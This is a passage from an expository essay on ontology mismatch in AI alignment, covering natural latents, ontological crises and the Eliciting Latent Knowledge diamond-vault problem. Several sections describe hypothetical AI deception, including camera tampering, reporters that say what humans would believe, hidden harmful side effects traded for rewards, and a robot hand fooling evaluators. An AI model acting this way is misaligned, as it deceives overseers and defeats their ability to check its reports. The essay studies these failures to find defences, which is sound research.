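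Removing a concept is also difficult. McGrath and colleagues point out in their preprint that chess concepts are entangled, so nobody can change whether a queen is open to capture without changing much else about the position. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its behaviour may be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues therefore present their results as correlations. King safety can be read from AlphaZero's activations, but AlphaZero may be using a different concept that usually gives the same answer.

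### Whether large networks end up with the same concepts

If capable networks all arrived at the same representation of the world, and people shared it, much of the ontology mismatch would disappear as machines improved. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue for the first of these conditions, claiming that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A picture of a cat and a sentence about a cat are both partial records of the same world, so a network that models either one well enough should represent the cat and its surroundings in a similar way. They expect larger models and more varied training to drive the convergence.

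*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the evidence comes from comparing which things different models place close together. One measure lists the nearest neighbours of each picture in a set according to each model. If two models each list ten neighbours for a picture of a cat and four are the same, that picture scores 0.4. Huh and colleagues report that this kind of similarity grows as models become larger and more capable, even between image models and text models.

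Most networks learn from photographs and text that people produced, so they could acquire human concepts from the data. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet it still developed many of the concepts that chess players use. McGrath and colleagues got similar probe results when they retrained it from a different random start.

Critics mostly question what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are becoming alike but finds no good reason to conclude that they reflect a deeper reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as representations grow, and calls for tests based on what models can do with their representations. Evidence about robots is also still scarce. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*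 (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied vision and language and have hardly explored models that predict the effects of actions.

Similar representations can also lead to different behaviour. At one point in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black can reply with a knight move or a pawn move, which many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured the pawn move. Someone inferring AlphaZero's concepts from its moves could easily mistake this for a difference in how the networks understand the position.

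Machines could converge with one another and still not with people. The vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested matched people's groupings well only after retraining. In chess, greater ability may even widen the gap. If AlphaZero's later layers represent chess better than human concepts do, a second program that converged on the same representation would also be hard for grandmasters to understand.

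Convergence would also not settle how to divide the shared representation into concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the same network, so the representation was identical in every run, but the autoencoders still produced different lists of features. Two networks that arrange everything the same way could likewise have more than one plausible dictionary between them. Deciding which entries correspond requires further assumptions, and the next section describes a mathematical condition under which two models' hidden variables match.

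## Translating a goal between two models of the same world

A person who wants a colleague to be happy has to infer happiness from signs such as a smile or a tone of voice. Happiness is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a world model (the internal model a person or machine uses to predict observations) uses to explain what is observed. John Wentworth (2020), in the forum post *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most of what people value is latent, including trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. A machine that learns a goal from people has to work out which of its own variables, if any, correspond to theirs. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

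### Goals that depend on what nobody sees

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

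The person's rankings depend on their estimates of the latent variables, but they care about the variables' actual values. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to believe that the friend is happy. A person's behaviour also gives no evidence of whether they care about things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

A complete physical description of the world would not solve the problem either, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Some latent variables in a person's world model may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopted this person's model would make bad predictions, but one with a better model might have no variable for ghosts.

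One reader of the post replied that no outside rule should settle such cases, because people have preferences about how to revise their goals. Someone whose values all rest on pleasing dead ancestors might stop believing the ancestors are still around, and could then give up those values, keep them for other reasons, or take "pleasing the ancestors" less literally. Wentworth agreed that such cases have no obviously correct answer, but still expected a general method to find the matching variable where there is one and report an error where there isn't.

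### A corridor with an extra cell

A single machine can face the same problem if it replaces its world model after someone has given it a goal. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the definition no longer applies.

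De Blanc looks for an ontology translation, a mapping that expresses the concepts of one ontology in terms of another. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the sensors stay the same, but he rejects this because a sensor reading only stands in for what the designers want, and the agent might tamper with the sensor.

He tests his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function (or reward function) assigns a value of 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

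The method looks for two maps. One, f, takes each cell of the new model to cells of the old one, and the other, g, goes back. Both are stochastic, which means that a cell can map to several cells with different probabilities. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict a step to the right in the new model, for example, the agent uses f to find its place in the old model, takes the step there, and uses g to translate the result back. If T is a model's table of moves and A is its table of observations, then for every action the maps should make

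g · T_old · f ≈ T_new and A_old · f ≈ A_new,

and the same should hold with the two models exchanged. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what really happens. A program then adjusts f and g, starting from random values, to make the total as small as possible. The best result from ten runs was this:

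| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The simulation is inaccurate in the middle. If the agent steps right from the third of the five cells, it always reaches the fourth, but the translated prediction gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. The inaccuracy does no harm here, because the agent can plan with its new model and needs only the translated utilities from the old one.

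The right end was also an easy goal to translate, because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose the goal had been the third of the four cells. The same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new third cell about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. This would satisfy a person who chose the old third cell because it is next to a door at that end. A person who chose it because it is two steps from a charger at the left end would want the new third cell instead. The translation can't take this difference into account, because both reasons led to the same cell in the old model and the reasons are not part of its input.

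### Two states that behave alike

One of de Blanc's requirements is that the maps depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. This causes trouble when two states behave identically but a person values them differently.

Suppose someone keeps their grandmother's ring in a drawer and wants it to be the original, not a perfect copy. The old model has one state for the original and another for the copy. The two states look the same, and neither ever changes into the other. If the new model also has two such states, matching original with original and copy with copy gives a mismatch of zero. Swapping them also gives zero, but it would make the agent value the copy. Random starting values determine which translation the program finds.

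The tie disappears if both models include an event that affects the two states differently. If a thief can replace the ring with a copy, the state can change from original to copy but never back. Only the correct matching preserves this one-way change, so structure is enough to identify the original even though the two rings always look the same.

However, a machine that learns its model from observations gains little by keeping two states that lead to the same observations. If the model has a single state for the ring, the mapping that best satisfies de Blanc's criterion for the first version of the example sends that state to original and copy with probability ½ each. The ring's utility is then 0.5 whatever happens to it, so the agent has no reason to keep it from being replaced.

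### What two parts of a gas have in common

De Blanc's method always produces a map, even when the choice is arbitrary. Another approach is to ask which concepts are certain to have a counterpart in the other model. Wentworth suggests in *The Pointers Problem* that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise trees, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, express this kind of repeated information as a mathematical condition.

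They consider two observers, here a person and a machine, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each observer's latent variable has to account for the whole connection between the two parts. They ask when the person can be sure that the person's latent variable is a function of the machine's, so that its value could in principle be worked out from the value of the machine's variable.

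The answer depends on whether a variable has two properties, mediation and redundancy. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, a variable mediates between two well-separated regions if, once its value is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. It is redundant if either region alone is enough to determine it. Temperature has both properties, at least to a very good approximation, and Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both a natural latent.

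| Variable | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the temperature is above 20°C | No | Yes |
| Position and speed of every molecule in the left region | Yes | No |

The second variable fails to mediate because it leaves out shared information. Someone who knows only that the gas is above 20°C can still learn about the right region by measuring the left one. The third variable includes information that the regions don't share, since someone measuring the right region can't determine where each molecule on the left is.

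### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The first theorem is that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose the machine's variable mediates between the regions but does not determine the temperature. Then the gas could be equally likely to be at 10°C or 30°C for some value of that variable. Because the variable mediates, the regions are independent once its value is known, so half the time one region would be at 10°C and the other at 30°C. But temperature is redundant, meaning both regions always give the same reading, so the machine's variable must determine the temperature.

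The second theorem concerns a person's variable that mediates. Such a variable is guaranteed to be a function of every mediator a machine might use if and only if it is also redundant. The "if" follows from the first theorem. The "only if" holds because the guarantee must cover a machine whose latent variable is a complete record of the left region. This record mediates, because someone who has it learns nothing new about the right region by looking at the left again. The person's variable must then be a function of this record, so the left region alone determines it. Another machine could record the right region instead, so the right region alone must also determine the person's variable, which makes it redundant.

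Neither half of this proof uses the fact that the person's variable mediates. That requirement excludes trivial cases such as a constant, which is redundant and a function of anything but explains nothing. With the requirement, exactly the natural latents have the guarantee. The first theorem is often enough for translating a goal. For example, someone who only cares whether the gas is above 20°C has a redundant variable that doesn't mediate, but every machine with a mediator still has the information that person needs.

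The second theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every possible machine, including one that stores a raw record of half the world, so a concept that isn't redundant may still have a counterpart in the machine that someone actually builds.

Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to find. An encrypted record of every molecule in the left region would determine the temperature, but nobody could work it out without the key. If people can run the machine's model, they can instead fix the value of the machine's mediator, have the model generate a left region consistent with that value, and measure the temperature of the generated gas. Under the theorem's assumptions, every region generated from the same value will give the same reading. But people first have to find the mediator among the machine's variables, and Wentworth and Lorell leave that work to others.

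*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an earlier forum post, considers a person who thinks a list of numbers came from rolls of a biased die, and a large neural network that predicts the same numbers by some complicated means. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must at least approximately encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too.

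### Two batches of a thousand flips

Real variables have these properties only approximately, so both theorems allow for error, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The mediation error is the information that the two parts still give about each other once the mediator is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing just one of the parts. The first theorem then becomes

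uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Their worked example is a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches usually favour the same side. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of ½.

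The limit is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. A more careful proof halves the limit to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem gives a useful answer here. A person who wants to know which side the coin favours can learn this from a machine that tracks the bias. The reverse doesn't work, because the median is a poor guide to the bias.

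### When the predictions differ

The theorems assume that both observers make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), a forum post by the same researchers, shows by counterexample that nearly equal predictions need not lead to nearly equal latents.

A million-bit message enters a channel, and a million bits come out. The person is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the machine is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler measure. But the person's natural latent is the message itself, with a million bits, while the machine's is empty because its model has almost no connection between input and output. Both latents satisfy the two conditions for a natural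 latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

Fifty bits is an enormous disagreement, even though it is small compared with a million. But the machine would switch to the person's view after seeing a single output that matched its input, since a million bits would almost never match by chance. So although the example rules out a general theorem, it matters less for observers who have watched the same channel operate.

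One reader of the post argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change a person's concepts completely, as when a short paper decides between two theories of how the brain works. In reply to a worry about what this means for alignment, a reader doubted that the data used to train AI differ from human experience in the way the example requires. The researchers' partial fix constructs each latent by regenerating every part of the data from the others. In the example, the two observers then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. The researchers also proved a limit for other cases, but they call it mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows.

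Another worry is that an AI can learn from data that people cannot use. The reply under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* was that the observers can disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they make the same predictions about the two parts in question. This is correct, but that condition excludes some of the most interesting cases. If a machine is better than the baker at predicting which loaves will be soggy, the two do not make the same predictions about bread, so the theorems guarantee nothing for those loaves.

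### Choosing the parts

The observers also need to divide what they observe into the same parts, because the choice of parts affects which natural latents exist. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives the example of three flips of a biased coin, with each flip as a separate part. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant, and no other variable is a natural latent either. With 1,000 flips divided into two batches of 500, the bias is a good natural latent.

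Dogs need similar treatment, because a single dog may have three legs and so be a poor guide to dogs in general. If each part is a random group of 1,000 dogs, either group is enough to estimate what dogs are usually like. In this respect, the learner who sees three Dalmatians has a harder task than the theorem's observers, because three similar dogs don't show what dogs in general have in common.

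Dividing a system into different parts can also give a different natural latent. In a cylinder of gas that exchanges heat and gas with its surroundings, the natural latent between two regions includes the temperature, pressure and density. If two such cylinders push against each other through a movable piston, their pressures become equal but their temperatures may differ, so the natural latent between the cylinders is pressure alone.

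In practice, people and machines may divide the same world into different parts. A person might see a kitchen as a set of objects, while a robot divides its camera image into squares. They would first have to find two sets of observations that both can predict, and the theorems do not provide a method for finding them.

### How often natural latents exist

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) illustrates this with a random bit and a copy of it. If the copy is always correct, the bit is a natural latent between the two. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two bits still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other, but the exact natural latent is gone because there is no informative variable that each bit determines with certainty.

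A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates how good an approximate natural latent can be when the two parts are noisy measurements that follow a bell curve. If a latent explains the whole connection between two nearly identical measurements, either measurement still adds about half a bit of information about the latent once the other is known. Letting the latent leave some of the connection unexplained helps, but at least one of the two errors will still be about a fifth of a bit.

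The same half bit appears when the latent is the bias of a coin or die, because a second batch of the same size always halves the variance of the estimate. For a nearly fair coin, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 flips and 1.1 after 2,000. With a million flips in each batch, the half bit corresponds to a drop in typical error from 0.05 to 0.035 points, which would hardly ever matter for a person's goals. The limit shows that perfect natural latents are rare, but a less precise concept, such as which side the coin favours, is usually enough for a person.

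To apply its result to a person and an AI, the post compares them to two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. One sees the front of an elephant and the other sees the back. This case is harder than the one in the theorems, where both observers predict both parts.

Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker kind of redundancy that is easier to test for in data. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up at the same temperature at which a person's goose pimples disappear. You can't work out the exact temperature from either the mirror or the skin, but once you have seen one, you learn nothing more about the temperature from the other. Temperature is therefore redundant only in the weaker sense, whereas "warm enough to fog the mirror" is redundant in the full sense. In *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent*, they tried to prove that whenever a variable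 is redundant in the weaker sense, there is one that is redundant in the full sense and nearly as good. Their first proof contained an error they could not repair, and they announced a new proof a year later.

### The colour of a cup and its owner

Suppose a person shows a robot which cup to bring by repeatedly choosing a red one. The two parts can be the left and right halves of the cup. Colour is redundant because either half is enough to see it. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with small patches in a picture of a bicycle. Colour doesn't fully mediate between the halves, because they also share their lighting and material, but the first theorem doesn't require it to. If the robot's latent variables explain the whole connection between the halves, they must determine the colour.

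This applies to the cup's apparent colour. A white cup in red light looks red from both sides, so neither half alone reveals the colour of the glaze. The theorem also covers only this one cup, whereas a person who wants red cups uses one concept of red for all of them. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. The post proves a theorem inspired by this question but does not explain how the theorem would answer it.

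Now suppose the person always chooses the cup that belongs to Maya, and the only sign of this is her name on the base. Take the base as one part and the rest of the cup as the other. The base identifies the owner, but the rest of the cup gives no information about who it is. If Maya and Tom are equally likely to own the cup, the redundancy error is one bit. The limit is then at least one bit, which is as large as the initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A robot could explain everything the two parts have in common by colour, shape and material, and treat the name as an isolated mark.

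Ownership may qualify if the parts are chosen differently. Suppose the robot watches the office for two months, and each month is treated as one part. In each month Maya drinks from the cup, washes it and objects when Tom takes it, so either month is enough to tell whose cup it is. Any variable that explains why the two months are alike would have to include this pattern. But the pattern shows who uses the cup, and that person may not own it. If Maya borrowed the cup from Tom in January and never gave it back, both months would suggest that it is hers, and a single message from January might be the only evidence that it is Tom's.

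The ring in the drawer is even harder, because no observation distinguishes the original from the copy. Natural latents therefore work best for goals that leave traces in many places. Much of what people care about depends on one past event, such as a purchase, a promise or a theft, and may leave one trace or none.

As with the brake light, a robot that represents colour may still act on something else.

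### Chairs, honesty and plain English

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely considering "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness". These last three are closer to the values that alignment researchers want machines to learn. The post proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness.

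Readers suggested harder examples. We group rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats together because one person can sit on each, though they have little in common physically. A machine with no use for seats might lack this category. Another reader proposed honesty. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as partners in communication. A far more capable AI might have a concept of honesty that excludes people the way ours excludes ants. That concept could fit every human example of honesty between equals and still permit the AI to deceive us.

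The post accepts that different agents will form different concepts, depending on their senses, experience and goals, but expresses the hope that some concepts are so useful that almost every agent will have them. The evidence in the previous section that networks often develop similar representations gives this hope some support. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also concedes that everyday concepts such as "car" are more complicated than a single natural latent. The plan is to build them from several latents, each natural for different parts of the world, and then extend the guarantees to the combination. Until someone does this, the theorems support claims about temperature and the bias of a coin much better than claims about friendship.

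A more basic objection to the pointers problem is that people could use words. One commenter on Wentworth's original post expected a very capable AI to understand English well enough that a person could pick out the right concept by describing it. A later commenter added that language models can already do this, and can identify which butter someone means when they ask for the butter.

Wentworth replied that an AI can understand what someone means without doing it. Suppose designers train an AI to make a person press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in exchange for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what the person wants, yet supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. To train the AI to give the person what they want, the designers would have to know which of its variables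 represent that, and connect its goal to those variables.

The first reader considered this a separate problem of motivation, since the AI and the person already agree on what the words refer to. That seems right for butter, because anyone can check that the robot brought the correct dish. It is less convincing for a side effect that only the machine has detected, because people cannot independently check that the machine uses words the same way they do.

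## Asking a machine what it knows about a diamond in a vault

If a machine has detected a side effect that people can't see, the obvious step is to ask it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how designers could train a machine to answer truthfully. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model uses to make its predictions but doesn't state in its output. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment.

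### Two ways to fit the same labels

In one thought experiment, a machine guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. One part of the machine, the predictor, uses recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The machine searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries it out. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond, and the predicted footage would look just as good.

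The predictor has to take the screen into account to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label examples where they are sure what happened, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and train the reporter to give the same answers.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. For example, the predictor may have no variable for the diamond's location, only a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The translator would find the points occupied by the diamond and convert them into an answer such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage,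 and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The labelled answers are demonstrations. People intend them as examples of telling the truth, but they are equally good examples of saying what a person would believe. People can confidently label only cases like the first two rows, so more labels won't distinguish between the two. Errors in the labels favor the human simulator. If the footage misleads people in 5 of 1,000 examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

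Ontology mismatch affects which reporter is easier to learn. If the predictor represented the world in human terms, the translator would only have to look up the variable for the diamond. The more the two ontologies differ, the more complicated the translator becomes, while the simulator stays the same because it depends only on how people think. The theorems about natural latents can guarantee that a translation exists, but not that training will find it.

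Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which parts of the machine's reasoning don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They don't expect the difference to be as tidy as people thinking in terms of objects while the machine models atoms.

### Better labels

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the search for a training method as a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. One coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, defeats a method, because the goal is a method that will still work on machines far more capable than people.

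One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the examples. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the example wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right, but will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

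AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. The counterexample is a case where this takes too much computation. A network can learn to predict how proteins fold without explaining why they fold that way, and an assistant able to explain everything the network has learned might need far more computation than the network itself. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than the unsafe machine.

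People could instead use a computer search to find the model of the world that predicts best, then adopt that model and use it to label examples. But the model may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", so its users could predict the footage very accurately and still be unable to answer the question.

### Penalising the human simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on complexity might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret the world, whereas the translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty might favour the translator. This can fail when the predictor's ontology is very unfamiliar. Suppose the simulator takes a billion numbers to specify. A translation from everyday objects might take a million, but a translation from fields to atoms to molecules to objects might take ten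 billion, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. It is meant to favor the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, over the simulator, which has to reason from the footage to a belief. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may be slow, and the training examples may not require difficult reasoning from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this proposal than about the earlier ones, because a cleverly chosen set of examples might give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

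The simulator also needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last, so designers could penalise reporters that rely on late results. But this penalty could favour the wrong reporter if a thief tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe would answer "yes" and receive a smaller penalty than the translator.

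### Consistency checks and other machines

Another approach compares a reporter's answers across many examples. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, and keeps halving the time. On the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second, and the camera misses it. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing has changed.

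This proposal won a prize in a contest that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022, which drew 197 entries. *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample that a small change in the predictor's activations may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" barely alters the description but reverses its meaning. An honest translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

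A broader check is to test whether all of a reporter's answers fit together. A reporter could pass by working out which answers will look consistent to the people checking them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter could need less computation than the translator, but they say their argument is far from watertight.

The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second machine infer the predictor's internal state. A truthful answer about a hidden theft would help, because the footage doesn't reveal the theft. But a code would help too. If the reporter answers 20 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, such as questions about the far side of the moon, the pattern of answers can carry any of about a million messages, whether or not the answers are true. Designers can restrict the wording, avoid irrelevant questions and require consistency.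 But people can't check whether someone tampered with the camera either, so the answer to that question could still be part of the code.

Another entry would let the predictor hand over some of its work to a machine that reasons like a person. An honest description of the situation would help the machine do that work. The counterexample is a false description in which a computer in the corner of the room is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs.

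A more conventional idea is to start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and update the reporter as the predictor improves. This might keep the reporter honest if each update is small. But a predictor can develop a new way of predicting alongside its old one. The reporter then needs a new translation, and adding a human simulator might be easier than learning one.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is easier than translating. Nobody has shown this for a real network, so the counterexamples show only that the proposals are not guaranteed to work. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

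### An argument that no general method exists

There is also an argument that automatic translation from a finite set of examples is impossible in general. It concerns a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases and produces a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and must answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, but it may sometimes answer "no" when the truth is "yes".

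Because every "yes" is correct, people can add the new case to the easy set. They can then train another predictor, apply the method to the larger set and gain at least one more case. If they can always find a suitable predictor, they can repeat this until they answer every case correctly, having started with only a few labels about simple situations.

But some strange situations seem to require information that the labels don't contain. If an operation turned a dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because it couldn't live on any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to these cases, the method would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds. The labels concern only plain facts, so it is hard to see where that information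 could come from.

This argument gives a reason for suspicion but isn't a proof. If there are infinitely many cases, adding them one at a time might never cover them all, just as someone could list even numbers forever without reaching 3. The guarantee against wrong "yes" answers is also stricter than most engineers would demand. If each round had a 99.9% chance of adding only correct cases, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without an error would be about 37%. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a method that is very reliable but imperfect, because such a method couldn't be repeated indefinitely without error.

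A good reply is that the method only has to handle questions with clear answers and can answer "unclear" to the rest. A machine that acts only on a clear "yes" would leave the diamond whole and unmirrored. The assumption that people can always find a suitable predictor also becomes less plausible as we include more unusual cases, so anyone who finds the conclusion about mirrored dogs incredible can reject that assumption instead.

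A defender of the argument can answer that recognising an unclear case also depends on knowing what people value. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and the labels don't distinguish mirroring from those changes. This is a difficulty for the question "Is the dog healthy?", but a much smaller one for the stolen diamond, because people would have no doubt about the answer if they could see behind the screen.

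### Whether alignment plans need a translation

Learning people's values directly would not avoid the problem. People's values concern human concepts, while an AI plans in terms of its own. If U_human scores situations as people describe them, the AI needs a score

U_AI(s) = U_human(τ(s)),

where s is a situation in the AI's ontology and τ translates it into the human one. A perfect theory of human error, able to separate Alice's preferences from her ignorance about the buildings, would supply U_human but not τ.

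Many designs contain a translation, τ, that nobody chose. When a model learns to predict people's ratings of robot videos, the implied τ maps each video to what people think is happening in it. This τ is the human simulator, so a robot trained on the predicted ratings learns to produce videos that look good to people. On this view, almost any plan to learn human values and then have an AI pursue them should explain how it gets a better τ.

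One objection is that ordinary training may produce the right translation without special effort. Similarly, engineers can usually ignore the theorems that no learning algorithm does better than the others across all possible problems, because real problems are much more orderly than the worst case. The comparison is reasonable, but engineers have seen ordinary learning succeed many times and have far less evidence about machines reporting facts that people can't check.

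The translation could also be part of the theory of human error. Someone who approves of a faked video would then be a person who values real diamonds but is mistaken about this one. This mostly renames the task, since the theory still has to describe, in the AI's terms, when people make this mistake.

A stronger objection is that some plans require less translation. If a machine reliably accepted correction, its designers might need to translate only a few concepts, such as "stop", and could leave the rest of what people care about until later.

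### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept that evaluators will be fooled and try to interpret their feedback correctly anyway. Their example is a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that assumes this approval was correct learns to put the hand in front of the ball, but one that knows the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball can learn that grasping is good. This is the same idea as inferring Alice's construal along with her preference, except that the person judges behaviour instead of producing it.

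In their theory, a person cares about a list of features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Lang and Forré use "ontology" for a function, λ, that gives the actual strength of each feature in a trajectory. The belief function, ε, gives the strength that the person believes each feature has, based on an observation such as a video. If R lists how much the person values each feature, then

true value = λ(trajectory) · R

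feedback = ε(observation) · R.

When the hand is in front of the ball, the strength of grasping is 0 according to λ and 1 according to ε. If the person gives a score of 1, grasping must be worth 1, and what the hand actually did is worth 0.

With several features, the system has to solve several equations. In another of their examples, a child scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
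|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and moral lessons −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness, so these are the only values that fit.

Only one value can be inferred for each trajectory if the λ of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of the ε's of observations that the person has judged. The trajectory's true value is then the same weighted sum of the person's scores for those observations. This condition is also necessary if the designers know nothing about R in advance.

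The system can therefore learn from a person who makes mistakes, provided it knows what the mistakes are, but it can't learn the value of a feature the person never notices. Suppose someone reviews computer code and never notices security flaws. Their feedback is the same whether flaws are worth −10 or +10 to them, so the system might reward flaws. One example in which the person notices a flaw is enough to settle the value of flaws, even if the person misses one in another example. Teaching risk measures a similar blind spot in a learner.

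### Using the machine's features instead of the person's

Nobody can write down a real person's λ and ε. Lang and Forré therefore replace them with functions built from the machine's features, λ̂ and ε̂. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that converts the machine's description of every trajectory into the person's:

Ψ λ̂(trajectory) = λ(trajectory).

The translation is belief-compatible if the same matrix also converts the beliefs, so that Ψ ε̂(observation) = ε(observation).

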